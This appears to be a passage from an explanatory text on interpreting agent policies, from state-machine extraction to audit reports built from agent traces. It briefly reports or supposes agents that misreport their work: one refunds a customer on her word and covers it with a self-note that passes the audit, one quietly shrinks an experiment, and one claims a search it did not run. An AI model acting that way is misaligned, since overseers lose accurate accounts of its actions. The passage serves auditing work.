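A recurrent network stores its memory as a list of numbers. At each step it updates the list using the new observation, then chooses an action based on the updated list. The fact that Dana is verified may be spread across many of these numbers, none of which has a label.

*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) introduced a way to turn a policy with memory into a Moore machine. The method uses autoencoders, networks trained to compress their input into a short code and rebuild the input from that code.

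1. Run the trained network and record its memory and its processed observation at every step.
2. Train one autoencoder on the memories and another on the observations. Each unit in the middle layer has to round its value to −1, 0 or 1, so a code might be (1, 0, −1, 1).
3. Insert the autoencoders into the network, so that each memory and each observation passes through its code before the network uses it.
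4. If the altered network plays worse, fine-tune it on the recorded runs until its action probabilities match the original network's.
5. Run the altered network and list the codes that occur. Each distinct memory code becomes a state, and a table records which state followed each pair of state and observation.
6. Minimise the machine by merging states, and then observations, that the table gives no reason to keep apart.

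The rounding in step 2 complicates training. Training makes small changes to a network that reduce its errors, but a small change to a value usually disappears when the value is rounded. Koul and colleagues use a standard workaround that ignores the rounding when calculating the corrections to the network.

A middle layer with B units can produce at most 3^B codes. For 64 units that is about 3.4 × 10³⁰, yet the machine for Pong had fewer than 400 states. The count is small partly because a run of 1,000 steps can visit at most 1,000 codes. The Atari games in these experiments were also deterministic, so an agent that always takes its highest-scoring action plays the same game every time, and further runs add no new codes. A trained network also uses only a small part of the possible memories, and similar memories often round to the same code.

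The researchers first tried the method on tasks where they knew the correct machine. In a family of counting tasks, they recovered it exactly in 11 of 12 set-ups. Another task was to accept strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, which takes four states. With 16 units, the method found 316 codes and minimised them to the correct four states. With 8 units, the altered network was only 96% accurate and the "minimal" machine had 115 states, which shows that a slightly faulty code can make a simple policy look very complicated.

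### The Atari machines

Koul and colleagues then extracted machines from networks trained on six Atari games. These are the results with 64 units for memory and 400 for observations:

| Game | States before minimising | States after | Observation symbols after | Machine's score | Original network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 373 | 3 | 10 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 1 | 1 | 1 | 21 | 21 |
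| Bowling | 49 | 33 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Boxing | 2,621 | 14 | 119 | 100 | 100 |
| Breakout | 1,888 | 8 | 30 | 415 | 773 |
| Space Invaders | 1,625 | 12 | 29 | 1,235 | 1,820 |

The Pong machine has one state for each action, and each observation leads to the same state whatever the previous state was, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy doesn't use memory. The Freeway and Bowling machines, by contrast, have a single observation symbol, so what is on the screen can't affect the action. The Freeway policy always moves up. The Bowling policy plays an opening sequence and then repeats a loop, which is hard to notice by watching it play.

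In Breakout and Space Invaders, the autoencoders reproduced some rare situations badly. After clearing the first board in Breakout, for example, the player has to press "fire" to continue. The altered network never did, and the game timed out.

### How a minimal machine can mislead

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) argue that minimising a finite-state machine can hide how the policy makes its decisions. Before minimisation, one machine for Boxing had 1,274 states and no decision points, which are states where the next state depends on the observation. The policy was following a fixed sequence. The minimal machine had 19 states, all of them decision points, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the agent was reacting to its opponent.

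A made-up game shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent always plays up, up, down, up while the screen shows frames 1 to 4. Its full machine is a chain:

1 (up) —frame 2→ 2 (up) —frame 3→ 3 (down) —frame 4→ 4 (up)

The table records what happens when the machine receives frame 2 in state 1, but not frame 3, because that combination never occurred. The minimisation procedure, which dates from 1959, can fill such gaps to make the machine as small as possible. It can therefore merge states 1, 2 and 4 into "Up", and treat frames 2 and 4 as the same symbol. In the new machine, frame 3 leads to "Down" and the other frames lead to "Up".

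This machine plays the same four moves, but the agent now seems to choose each one by looking at the screen. In a deterministic game, each frame also identifies the time step, so "press down at step 3" and "press down on seeing frame 3" fit the record equally well. The same problem affects the conclusion that the Pong policy doesn't use memory. Danesh and colleagues extracted two full machines for Pong, each with more than 380 states. They found two decision points in one machine and none in the other.

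The gaps can also leave more than one way to merge states. Li and colleagues point out that one history may be compatible with two others that conflict with each other. It could then be grouped with either, and the resulting machines would represent the agent's memory differently.

Filling the gaps can even change how well the policy performs, if new runs reach them. In Lunar Lander, where the starting conditions vary, a full machine scored 205 and its 19-state minimal version scored 147, probably because new landings produced combinations of state and observation missing from the record.

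Danesh and colleagues therefore start from the full machine. They draw each stretch without decisions as a single arrow, unroll loops that the agent always repeats the same number of times, and combine parallel arrows. This makes the diagram much smaller without changing what the machine does, and leaves the decision points visible.

For each decision point, the method takes two observations that lead to different branches and calculates how much each pixel contributes to the difference between their codes. It then tests whether the branches matter by "functional pruning", which removes the least-used branch, sends the machine down the most-used one instead, and restores the removed branch only if the score falls.

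In Pong, a main decision point came up once per round, and the two screens that led to different branches were almost identical. The calculation highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles. The ball starts in a very slightly different place in odd and even rounds. Removing all but one branch still left the policy with a perfect score. The same could be done at every decision point in all seven Atari games studied. One Ms. Pac-Man machine went from 34 decision points to none, and its score rose from 3,060 to 3,080.

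The original networks still responded to the screen. The ball's position affected which branch the Pong policy took, but this made no difference to the score. Similarly, a refund agent might choose between two email templates based on whether the order number is odd. A path that mentions the order number would then be faithful to the computation, even though the choice wouldn't matter to the shop. The pruned machine would always use the same template, so it would no longer describe what the agent does.

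Observations mattered more in tasks with random variation. A pruned machine for cart-pole kept two decision points, which mostly switch between pushing left and pushing right according to the pole's velocity. For Lunar Lander, pruning only reduced the decision points from 249 to 230, too many to describe simply. In randomised versions of the Atari games, different runs mostly passed through different states, so they shared little structure. Danesh and colleagues suggest that the method may be inadequate for these games, or that the networks may really have stored many separate action sequences.

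### Does the machine still describe the original network?

Earlier methods built a machine separate from the network. Koul and colleagues put the codes inside the network itself, which they see as an advantage. For Freeway and Bowling, inserting the autoencoders didn't change the score, even without fine-tuning.

In Breakout, by contrast, inserting the autoencoders reduced the score from 773 to 25, and fine-tuning then raised it to 415. The altered network gained most of its final skill by learning to imitate the original's outputs, which is distillation, so it may have learned to store different information from the original. The toy Pong tree showed that even equal scores, as in Boxing, don't guarantee equal choices. The machine is therefore good evidence about the altered network, but how well it describes the original still depends on how well the two networks agree.

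Reading codes from a network's memory without altering the network can miss some of what it remembers. Li and colleagues tried this on a version of the robot task that needs two bits of memory. The code contained only 1.06 bits because the network's ordinary memory was still running alongside it and held the rest. They conclude that information must pass from one step to the next only through the code. A researcher can meet that condition by altering the network, but then has to show that the alteration didn't change how it decides.

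A network also may not have learned the states its task seems to require. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained recurrent networks to steer hidden state machines towards a winning state. The agent chose about half of the inputs, and the environment chose the rest at random. Allchin tested whether a simple classifier could read the machine's true state from the network. The classifier failed on 86 of the 103 machines in which no input ever leads from two different states to the same one. Most of those agents also earned little reward. In these experiments, good performance usually meant that the network had encoded the state, but there were rare exceptions.

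### Larger problems and newer networks

*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) extracts controllers for much larger problems, using only the recurrent policy's recorded observations and actions. One method merges points in different runs when the behaviour that follows is statistically similar. The other trains a new network with a fixed number of discrete memory states, which avoids the 3^B possible codes of Koul's method and allows random transitions between states.

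In a drone task with 520,000 possible situations, the original policy network reached the goal 61% of the time, and a controller with three memory states reached it 58% of the time. A program can calculate the controller's success rate exactly, but the network's has to be estimated from simulations.

A controller with only three memory states can still be hard to read, because it chooses each action from the memory state and the current observation together. In a pursuit task with 158,000 possible observations, a three-state controller can need a table of up to 474,000 rows. A small memory can also be too restrictive. When one policy had to work across 7,056 variants of an avoidance task, the controller fell further behind the network as the network improved. Hudák and colleagues replaced the discrete memory with a continuous one, and the gap disappeared, so the memory limit was the cause.

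In *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to robots. They grouped a robot's observations into clusters, learned a state machine from the sequences of clusters and actions, and trained a second network to correct the machine's rough movements. They built one such system from the internal representations of FLOWER, a pretrained model that turns images and instructions into robot actions. On a fixed sequence of five tasks, the system succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 91% for FLOWER.

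The improvement is useful for control, but it means the new system doesn't behave exactly like FLOWER. The machine also leaves some choices unexplained. In a Lego-stacking task, it branches after the robot grasps a brick, but the correcting network's movements determine which branch the robot follows, so the path shows which branch was taken while the reason remains inside a neural network.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have no recurrent memory to replace with a code and instead work from the whole preceding sequence at each step. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) therefore uses the activations just before the output as the state. Its algorithm has the transformer label chosen sequences, proposes a machine, and searches for a sequence that the two label differently. With one-layer transformers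 trained on seven simple languages, it recovered the exact machine in every run for five of them. It did badly on parity (whether the number of 1s is odd) because the transformers hadn't learned the rule for long sequences, so there was no small machine to find.

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports similar structure in larger models. These were versions of GPT-2, with up to 744 million parameters, trained to track a changing state. They processed sequences but did not act as agents.

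A state machine found in a transformer may not have come from training. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a process with four hidden states, then grouped their activations into four clusters. When the symbols gave clear clues to the hidden state, the clusters recovered the process's transition probabilities with an error of 0.114, compared with 0.379 when the labels were shuffled. But an untrained transformer did almost as well, with an error of 0.120, because much of the apparent state machine came from the input and even random weights preserved it.

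With less informative symbols, training did reduce the error, from 0.271 to 0.221. Swapping in activations from a different cluster changed the output more than swapping within a cluster, which suggests that the network used the distinction between clusters. When the symbols gave very little information, the recovered transitions were no better than those from random labels. X does not claim that frontier language models contain such machines, and testing for one would be harder because natural language has no known set of true states to compare it with.

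## How is one run of a tool-using agent turned into a decision path?

A decision tree or a state machine summarises how a policy behaves across many situations, but when a customer disputes one refund, the shop needs an account of a single run. The language model behind the shop's agent may belong to another company that doesn't let anyone inspect the network, but the shop still has the trace of that run.

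### What a trace records and omits

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* is a draft standard for logging agents. For each call, the log can include the operation, the model that answered, its settings, the amount of text it read and wrote, why it stopped, and any error. It includes the chat history, the model's replies, the system instructions and the list of available tools only if a developer turns on recording for them. OpenTelemetry warns that messages may contain personal data and advises against logging tool lists by default because they can be large. A shop that kept the defaults might know that its agent called the model three times, but have no copy of Dana's message or of the 30-day rule the model was given.

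Even with everything switched on, the standard has no field for an option that the agent considered and rejected. The nearest substitute is a set of candidate replies, which the log can keep if the model is set to write several, but it usually writes only one. The standard also has no field for the scores the network gives to possible next words, so the log entry would be the same whether "refund" beat "deny" narrowly or easily. The entry also wouldn't show how much Dana's message influenced the choice compared with the lookup result.

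Two runs can also leave the same log even though the agent acted for different reasons. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe an agent that investigates a database fault and checks the listener, the program that accepts connections. In one run it checks the listener because it is working through every layer of the system in order, and in another because it has noticed a telling code in an error message. The tool call and the saved state are identical at that step. Vispute and Kadam propose that the agent also record at every step its intent, what it concluded from the result and how that changes its plan. They acknowledge that the agent may be rationalising when it writes these entries, so a separate test is needed to determine whether the stated intent caused the action.

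Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who give agents tasks lasting from a few minutes to more than 19 hours. All 12 had difficulty reconstructing what an agent had chosen and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. Another saw an agent discard promising hypotheses with no visible reasoning. A better display of the trace would make the sample limit easier to notice, because it was part of the experiment's design, but it couldn't show why the agent dropped the hypotheses if the agent never wrote down its reasons.

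### From a raw log to a checked report

Vineis and colleagues turn a trace into a structured report, and then into a short narrative for readers without technical training. A language model reads the trace and proposes entries for the report, while ordinary code checks the entries and assigns labels. The process has seven steps:

1. **Normalise the trace.** Software converts logs from different systems into a single format, a sequence of actions and observations. Each observation has one of six types: user query, tool input, tool output, reflection, error or final response. Keeping tool inputs apart from tool outputs separates what the agent wrote from what it received.
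2. **Split the goal into requirements.** These are small conditions that can be checked independently. Some concern the content of the answer and others its format.
3. **Infer what the agent treats as settled.** For each step, the language model looks at the agent's next action and judges whether the agent is acting as if each requirement has been met.
4. **Cite the evidence.** The model points to the entries in the trace that support each requirement. Internal evidence comes from the agent's own reflections and tool inputs, and external evidence from tool outputs and other feedback.
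5. **Check the citations.** Code discards any claim that doesn't point to a real entry of the right type. An optional check also requires the cited text to entail the requirement.
6. **Compare behaviour with evidence.** Fixed rules give each requirement a label at each step.
7. **Write the narrative.** A language model puts the report into prose, under instructions to mention only what the report contains.

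The label in step 6 depends on three yes-or-no answers, so there are eight possibilities:

| Does the next action treat the requirement as settled? | Internal evidence? | External evidence? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | fully grounded |
| yes | yes | no | self grounded |
| yes | no | yes | externally grounded |
| no | no | no | genuine gap |
| yes | no | no | ungrounded |
| no | yes | no | missed internal evidence |
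| no | no | yes | missed external evidence |
| no | yes | yes | missed recognition |

Vineis and colleagues count the top four labels as cases where the agent's behaviour matches the evidence and the bottom four as mismatches. The labels don't indicate whether the agent's answer is correct, so an agent that relies on a tool with out-of-date records can be externally grounded and still give a wrong answer.

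### A refund paid on the customer's word

Suppose Dana asks for a refund on the kettle from order 1042, writing that it came last week. It actually arrived 45 days ago, but the agent never looks up the order.

| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | verify(Dana) | identity confirmed |
| 1 | refund(1042) | run ends |

The shop requires a confirmed customer identity and an order that arrived no more than 30 days ago. The method normally takes its requirements from the user's request, but Dana's request doesn't mention a time limit. To use the method on a refund desk, someone would have to add the shop's rules to the goal.

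The labels for step 0 depend on the next action, the refund. Paying only makes sense if both requirements are settled, so the method infers that the agent treats them as settled. The "verify" result supports the first requirement, so that requirement is externally grounded. No tool has returned a delivery date, so if Dana's own claim doesn't count as evidence, the second requirement is ungrounded. The narrative should then report that the agent paid without evidence of when the order arrived.

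In the correct run from earlier, the agent calls "lookup" after "verify". At step 0, the delivery date's label is "genuine gap", because the agent has no evidence and acts accordingly. Once the lookup shows that the order arrived 12 days ago and the agent pays, the label changes to "externally grounded". If the agent looked up the order again instead of paying, the label would be "missed external evidence".

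Suppose that in the faulty run the agent writes a note to itself before paying: "The order came last week, so it is within 30 days." This note is a reflection, which counts as internal evidence. The delivery date is therefore labelled "self grounded", one of the labels for behaviour that matches the evidence. The report no longer shows the mismatch, even though the agent has only repeated Dana's claim.

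This problem is less likely to arise in question answering, where users mostly ask for facts rather than assert them. A refund desk could word the requirement more strictly, as "a tool result shows that the order arrived no more than 30 days ago". The agent's note doesn't entail that, so the label would go back to "ungrounded". The shop could also treat "self grounded" as a warning whenever money is involved.

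We also cannot tell from the next action whether an agent considers the delivery date settled or has never considered it, because it pays in the same way in both cases. The agent that responds only to the length of the message would be labelled externally grounded in the correct run, because it looked up the date before it paid.

### How accurate are the reports?

Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces of agents answering questions. Two of the agents were their own and could use tools such as web search, a calculator and a PDF reader. Each attempted 116 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, and 100 from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several sources. The other 116 traces came from TRAIL, a published collection based on the same GAIA questions. The TRAIL traces consist mostly of the agent's reasoning and show no explicit calls to outside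 tools.

To measure accuracy, they had human annotators fill in the structured report for 32 traces, working from the original logs. The score is the share of the annotators' entries that the automatic report reproduced:

score = (number of matching requirement entries) / (number of requirement entries in the human report)

A run with five steps and two requirements has ten entries, and an entry scores zero if any part of it is wrong, including the label or the cited evidence. The method scored 0.816 on average. The same language model scored 0.061 when it received the same normalised traces, requirements and report format but had to write the whole report in one go, and 74% of those reports scored zero.

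One bad citation makes an otherwise correct entry count as wrong, so a score of 0.061 doesn't mean that 94% of what the model wrote was false. The model was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is lightweight, and a stronger model might do better in a single attempt. But the method used the same model to read the traces, so the improvement came from dividing up the work and checking it.

The scores by length of run, averaged over the three agents, were:

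| Steps in the run | Traces | Score with the full method | Score when prompted directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 21 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| 11 to 30 | 7 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| 31 or more | 4 | 0.94 | 0.00 (3 traces) |

The method scores higher on longer runs, probably because the length groups contain different agents. All eight TRAIL traces are in the shortest group, and they averaged only 0.64. The longest group contains four runs, all by the same agent. Vineis and colleagues see no evident decline with length, which fits these figures, but four runs are too few to show that the method works on long runs.

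They also counted how often each approach failed to produce anything usable in 20 attempts. The full method never failed. The directly prompted model failed to produce a structured report for 14 of the 548 traces. When asked to skip the report and write a narrative from the raw trace, it failed for 99, partly because some of those traces were too long for the free version of Gemini that the researchers used. The quality comparisons leave out the failures.

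Human raters gave 97% of the full method's narratives a positive overall rating, compared with 31% of those written directly from the trace. They found most of the latter reasonably complete, but judged 46% of them unfaithful to the trace.

The researchers used another language model to judge narratives for the whole collection, and it was much more lenient than the human raters. Of 23 direct narratives rated by both, the judge approved 83% overall and the human raters 22%. Across all the narratives rated by both, the judge flagged only 11 of the 33 that the human raters had marked down overall. It did better when it could compare a narrative with the structured report, flagging 14 of the 16 that the human raters considered unfaithful to the trace. The large-scale ratings favour the full method, but the judge's leniency makes them a poor guide to how many bad explanations would reach users.

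None of these tasks involved an action like paying a refund. The annotators also filled in the same form that the software did, so 0.816 measures how well the method applies its own scheme. An agent's reasons could still fall outside that scheme.

### Linking steps by the data they share

Wu and colleagues organise a run by which outputs fed which inputs. Their system, AgentTrails, divides the log into tool calls and the things those calls produce, such as files, record numbers and returned values. It links an earlier output e_j to a later call a_i when the call's inputs mention that output:

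e_j → a_i if K(e_j) ∩ refs(a_i) ≠ ∅ and j < i

Here K(e_j) is the set of strings that identify the output, such as a filename or web address, and refs(a_i) is the set of references in the later call's inputs. The condition j < i means that a call can depend only on earlier outputs.

Some dependencies are less explicit, as when a search reuses a term from an earlier result without naming the result. AgentTrails stores these matches as candidates, and a language model can then suggest changes to the graph. The software accepts a change only if it refers to existing items, follows the order of events and fits the format. AgentTrails keeps exact links, candidates and the model's changes distinguishable, so a reader can see which links are guesses.

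Wu and colleagues demonstrate the system on a physics problem about an imaginary hydrogen atom whose electron has a spin of 3/2. The agent has to find the frequency of a transition between two energy levels. The log is a long series of calls, with related ones sometimes far apart. The graph shows that several independent quantities are used to calculate one constant, which is used to calculate two energy shifts, and those determine the frequency. A physicist can use the graph to check that the final number depends on earlier tool results.

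This approach suits calculations because each result goes into the next step, but a decision may depend on a finding that the agent never passes on. In Dana's correct run, the call "refund(1042)" contains only an order number. If the lookup result repeats that number, AgentTrails would probably link the lookup to the refund, but it would draw the same link if the order had arrived 45 days ago. The delivery date never appears in a later call, so exact matching can't connect it to the refund. The method of Vineis and colleagues can, because it uses a language model to judge which requirement the date supports. The accuracy of the connection then depends on the model's judgement.

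It isn't yet clear how accurate AgentTrails is. Wu and colleagues marked 234 correct links by hand in ten traces and call the early results promising, but they give no figures for them and haven't assessed the system on very long traces.

### Showing the forks behind a result

A decision path can be accurate and still leave out the choice that mattered. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and 6 adults. The teacher checks the agent's steps against the website, finds them correct and approves the purchase. On arrival there is a surcharge, because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state. The price was correct under that assumption, but the teacher didn't know the agent had made it.

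An Agentic Path Map displays these forks after the agent has finished, with the alternatives at each one and the results they lead to. At the refund desk, suppose the shop's rule says "30 days" without specifying calendar days or working days. An order arrived 31 calendar days ago, which is only about 22 working days. The agent counts calendar days and refuses the refund. A path map would show the refusal next to the refund that the other reading allows, and the shop could decide which reading it meant.

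Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues searched ten related research areas to work out how such maps might look. They found 2,402 papers and narrowed them to 56 that describe displays of multiple options. From these they drew up eight design choices, such as how many alternatives to show, whether the user or the agent generates them, and what explanation to add.

A study with 48 people who knew some statistics then tested the effect of the number of paths shown. Each participant considered two questions: whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, and whether the size of a group of capuchin monkeys affects its chance of winning a fight. For each question, an AI agent analysed the data in nine defensible ways defined by experts, and the results ranged from negative to positive. For one question, participants saw a single analysis, always the one with the highest or lowest result.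 For the other, they saw either all nine or just three (the lowest, the middle and the highest). They gave their own estimate before and after seeing the analyses.

The main measure was how far people moved towards an extreme result:

weight of advice = (estimate afterwards − estimate before) / (displayed result − estimate before)

Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and moves to 6 has a weight of 0.6. A weight of 0 means ignoring the result, and 1 means adopting it completely.

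Showing several paths reduced this weight by about 0.28, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 0.41. Participants also gave final estimates closer to the middle of the nine results, though that effect was less certain. They took over two minutes longer and reported more mental effort, but the range of answers they considered plausible hardly widened. Showing nine paths instead of three added little, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest a small sample as a compromise.

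People rarely thought of alternatives without help. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific variable or statistical model they would change. This is a problem for any method that gives users one path and relies on them to notice what is missing.

The single analysis in the study was always the most extreme of the nine, and an agent whose one answer was near the middle would have misled people less. Experts chose the alternatives, so the study doesn't show whether an agent can find its own forks. A fork on the map is an option that was open to the agent, but it may have played no part in the network's computation.

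Suh and colleagues instead show alternatives that came up during the run. Their Atlas system draws a tree with the user's research goal at the root and branches for the directions the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out. It includes a written reason for each branch ruled out. In one example, the agent identifies six directions for research on why a search technique fails, and pursues three. It rules out another because the question is too vague given the available literature, but the user decides it is worth revisiting.

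In a study, 14 researchers each reviewed two long runs, one in Atlas and one in an ordinary chat workspace, with the full transcript available in both. They reported that Atlas made the agent's decisions clearer and took less effort, but these self-reports don't show that they understood the runs more accurately.

### What the finished path can establish

The links in a finished path differ in how well they are supported. *From Agent Traces to Trust* distinguishes links that the software logged, links that a person or model inferred afterwards, and links that the agent declared. The path for Dana's faulty refund contains all of these:

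| Part of the path | Basis |
|---|---|
| The agent received "identity confirmed", then paid | logged |
| The agent treated the delivery date as settled | inferred from the payment |
| The agent paid because the order came last week | declared in the agent's note |

The survey also separates influence from support. Dana's false statement may have caused the payment without justifying it. The log can show that the statement was present when the agent paid, but we would need an intervention to find out whether the agent would have refused without it.

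For the shop, the most useful finding is probably that the agent never looked up the order. But the lookup could also be missing because the log is incomplete. Vispute and Kadam therefore propose recording tool calls, shell commands and file changes with separate software that the agent can't alter, then comparing this record with the agent's own account. In their example, an agent says it searched the Montreal region, but the call it sent was for Ashburn, so the comparison exposes the error without relying on the agent's explanation.

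People can alter logs too. None of the observability and provenance systems in the survey has reported protection against later changes, so a customer or regulator has to trust whoever holds the log. If the log is complete and unaltered, it proves that the agent confirmed Dana's identity and paid her without any record of when the kettle arrived. The shop can act on that without knowing what in the network led to the payment.

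## How are many runs combined into one map of an agent's decisions?

A trace of one run can show that the agent paid Dana without looking up her order, but not how often it does this. Comparing hundreds of logs by eye is impractical, so researchers combine them into a single state machine, with arrows that show which steps followed which and how often. Unlike the state machines extracted from a network's memory, these can be built from logs alone, so a shop can make one for a model it can't inspect.

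The usual method replaces each step with a general label, arranges the runs in a tree, and then merges parts of the tree. Merging makes the map small enough to read, but it can add paths that no run took.

### Choosing the labels

The calls "lookup(1042)" and "lookup(2077)" are for different orders, and a map that treated them as different steps would need a new branch for every order. Abstraction replaces both with the label "lookup". The full set of labels is called the alphabet.

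The set of labels limits what the map can show. If every lookup has the same label, the map can show that some lookups lead to a refund and others to a denial, but not that the delivery date made the difference. Separate labels, such as "lookup: recent order" and "lookup: late order", would show that. But each extra label spreads the same runs over more categories, which leaves fewer examples of each.

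Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, use fixed rules to label each message. If a message contains a tool call, the label is the tool's name. Otherwise, it is an action tag, a command, or the message's sender and type. They applied such rules to twelve public datasets, covering tasks such as coding, web browsing and customer service, and got sets of 6 to 42 labels. For SWE-agent, a coding agent, they first had to sort 175 different commands into seven groups.

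### A tree of every run

Suppose the shop has 100 logs. In 50 of them, the agent verifies the customer, looks up the order and pays. In the other 50, it looks up the order first, finds that it arrived too long ago, and denies the refund without checking who is asking. A prefix tree stores these runs as branches:

- Start → verify → lookup → refund (50 runs)
- Start → lookup → deny (50 runs)

Two runs share a branch until their steps first differ. The tree therefore has two "lookup" nodes, one for lookups that follow a verification and one for lookups that come first.

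Every path in a prefix tree is the beginning of a logged run, so the tree has no place for new sequences, which agents often produce. Cho and colleagues count 1,730 different sequences in 2,000 runs of SWE-agent. One older method merged very little of the tree for these runs and produced a machine with 59,510 states.

### Merging by the last activity

Cho and colleagues merge all the nodes that the same activity leads to, so the two "lookup" nodes become one. The resulting machine has one state for each activity, plus the start state. They then remove any arrow that occurred only once across all the runs, unless it is the only way out of its state.

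For the refund agent, this gives five states. For the twelve datasets, it gives 7 to 43, always one more than the number of labels. These machines are therefore small because of the choice of labels, and their size doesn't by itself show that the agents behave simply.

To check a machine, the researchers replay runs that they didn't use to build it:

replay fitness of a run = (steps the machine can follow) / (steps in the run)

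The run "verify, refund" would score 1/2 on the refund machine, which has an arrow from Start to "verify" but none from "verify" to "refund". A dataset's fitness is the average over its runs, and it was at least 0.997 on all twelve datasets.

A high fitness score is easy to get, though, because a machine with a single state that allows any step at any time scores 1. One of the rival methods produced such a machine. Cho and colleagues therefore also replayed false runs. On the eight datasets of real runs with success labels, their machines rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of real runs whose steps had been shuffled.

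They also calculate how many runs it takes to see every arrow at least once. If the full machine has r arrows, each of which appears in at least a share p of runs, the chance of missing any of them is at most δ after

N ≥ (1/p) × ln(r/δ) runs.

SWE-agent has 51 arrows that each appear in at least 1% of runs. Reducing the chance of missing any of them to 5% takes about 693 runs. The formula assumes that runs are independent, which is only roughly true. An arrow that appears in one run in a thousand would need about ten times as many runs.

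### A path that no run took

After the merge, the refund machine has these arrows:

| From | To | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Start | verify | 50 |
| Start | lookup | 50 |
| verify | lookup | 50 |
| lookup | refund | 50 |
| lookup | deny | 50 |

Half of the runs that leave "lookup" go to "refund", and the merged machine no longer distinguishes how they got there. It therefore allows four complete paths, and gives each a probability of 25%:

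- verify → lookup → refund
- verify → lookup → deny
- lookup → refund
- lookup → deny

The second and third never happened. Someone auditing the agent from this map would conclude that a quarter of all requests end with a refund to a customer whose identity nobody checked, although the logs contain no such case.

Replay fitness doesn't reveal the problem, because merging only adds to the runs a machine accepts, so every real run still scores 1. The random and shuffled sequences don't reveal it either, because they are much further from normal behaviour than a run that skips one check. Deleting a single step from a real run is a closer test. On the three customer-service datasets from τ²-Bench, the machines accepted 20% to 39% of the runs altered this way. Some of these acceptances are harmless, since a run without its last step is still the beginning of a real run. But a skipped identity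 check is also a missing step, so machines that accept this many altered runs are a weak safeguard against it.

The machine needs to allow some sequences that aren't in the logs. Most of the new runs in the experiments had an order of steps that never occurred in the training data, and they replayed successfully because each pair of neighbouring steps had occurred before. The machine accepts the invented refund for the same reason, since "start, lookup" and "lookup, refund" both occurred in real runs, though never in the same one.

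### What the last activity can predict

Because the machine's state is just the last activity, its predictions are practically identical to those from a table that counts how often each activity follows each other one. Cho and colleagues confirm this on all twelve datasets. They also trained a small recurrent network on the same sequences, which could use up to 50 earlier activities. The table below shows how often each method predicted the next activity correctly:

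| Dataset | Always guessing the most common activity | Merged machine | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 49% | 66% | 85% |
| τ²-Bench telecom | 33% | 62% | 81% |
| τ²-Bench retail | 27% | 73% | 81% |
| τ²-Bench airline | 31% | 69% | 80% |

The last activity is informative, but the rest of the history matters too. The researchers also report 100% accuracy for the machine on SWE-smith, another coding dataset, where the recurrent network reached 86%. That is hard to reconcile with their diagram of the agent, in which a tool result can lead to either a command or an edit. A predictor that uses only the last activity can't be right every time if the same activity is commonly followed by either of two others.

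The machine can also help a language model make predictions. Given only the run so far, GPT-4.1-mini correctly predicted the next activity in the retail data 28% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 53% with a list of typical successful workflows, and to 65% with the machine's probabilities and common continuations. Accuracy was higher with the machine than with the workflows on all eight datasets in this comparison, by 1 to 25 percentage points. But tool results count as activities too, so some of these predictions have little to do with the agent's choices. In the example Cho and colleagues print, the correct next activity is the tool's reply to a call to fetch the order details.

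The other use they test is predicting whether a run will fail. They replay each run and give a classifier measurements for each state, such as the number of visits, message length and number of errors, along with how improbable the transitions were. The score is the chance that the classifier rates a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. On new runs, the scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.94.

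These results are weaker evidence about the map than they seem. Replay fitness alone scored about 0.5, because failed runs follow the same arrows as successful ones. In τ²-Bench, machines built separately from the successes and the failures had identical structures and differed only in how often runs took each arrow. On SWE-agent, a simple classifier scored 0.81 with the measurements for each state and 0.79 with statistics of the activity sequence, which need no machine. Even that small gain may come from the message lengths and error counts, which the sequence statistics leave out.

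Cho and colleagues also simulated a monitor that stops a SWE-agent run when it cycles through the same states too much. At one setting, 86% of the runs it flagged were failures, compared with 84% of all runs. At the strictest setting, it raised no false alarms and caught 11% of the failures.

### Merging only when the futures match

Alergia, an algorithm from 1994, is more careful about what it merges. It compares what happened after each of two nodes and merges them only if the difference could plausibly be chance. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking*, extend it to systems that respond to inputs, and set three conditions for merging two nodes:

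1. They have the same label.
2. Each possible next step is about equally frequent after both.
3. Every pair of matching successors also meets these conditions, and so on down the tree.

The second condition uses a formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to stray from the true one. Suppose n₁ runs continue from the first node and f₁ of them take a particular next step, while n₂ runs continue from the second node and f₂ of them take that step. The frequencies are compatible if

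|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < (√(1/n₁) + √(1/n₂)) × √(½ ln(2/α))

The parameter α limits the chance of wrongly keeping apart two nodes that belong together. With α = 0.05, the last factor is about 1.36.

In the refund logs, the agent always pays after the first kind of lookup and never after the second, so the difference in frequency is 1, the largest possible. Whether Alergia keeps the lookups apart depends on how many runs there are:

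| Runs of each kind | Observed difference | Difference must be below | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.38 | kept apart |
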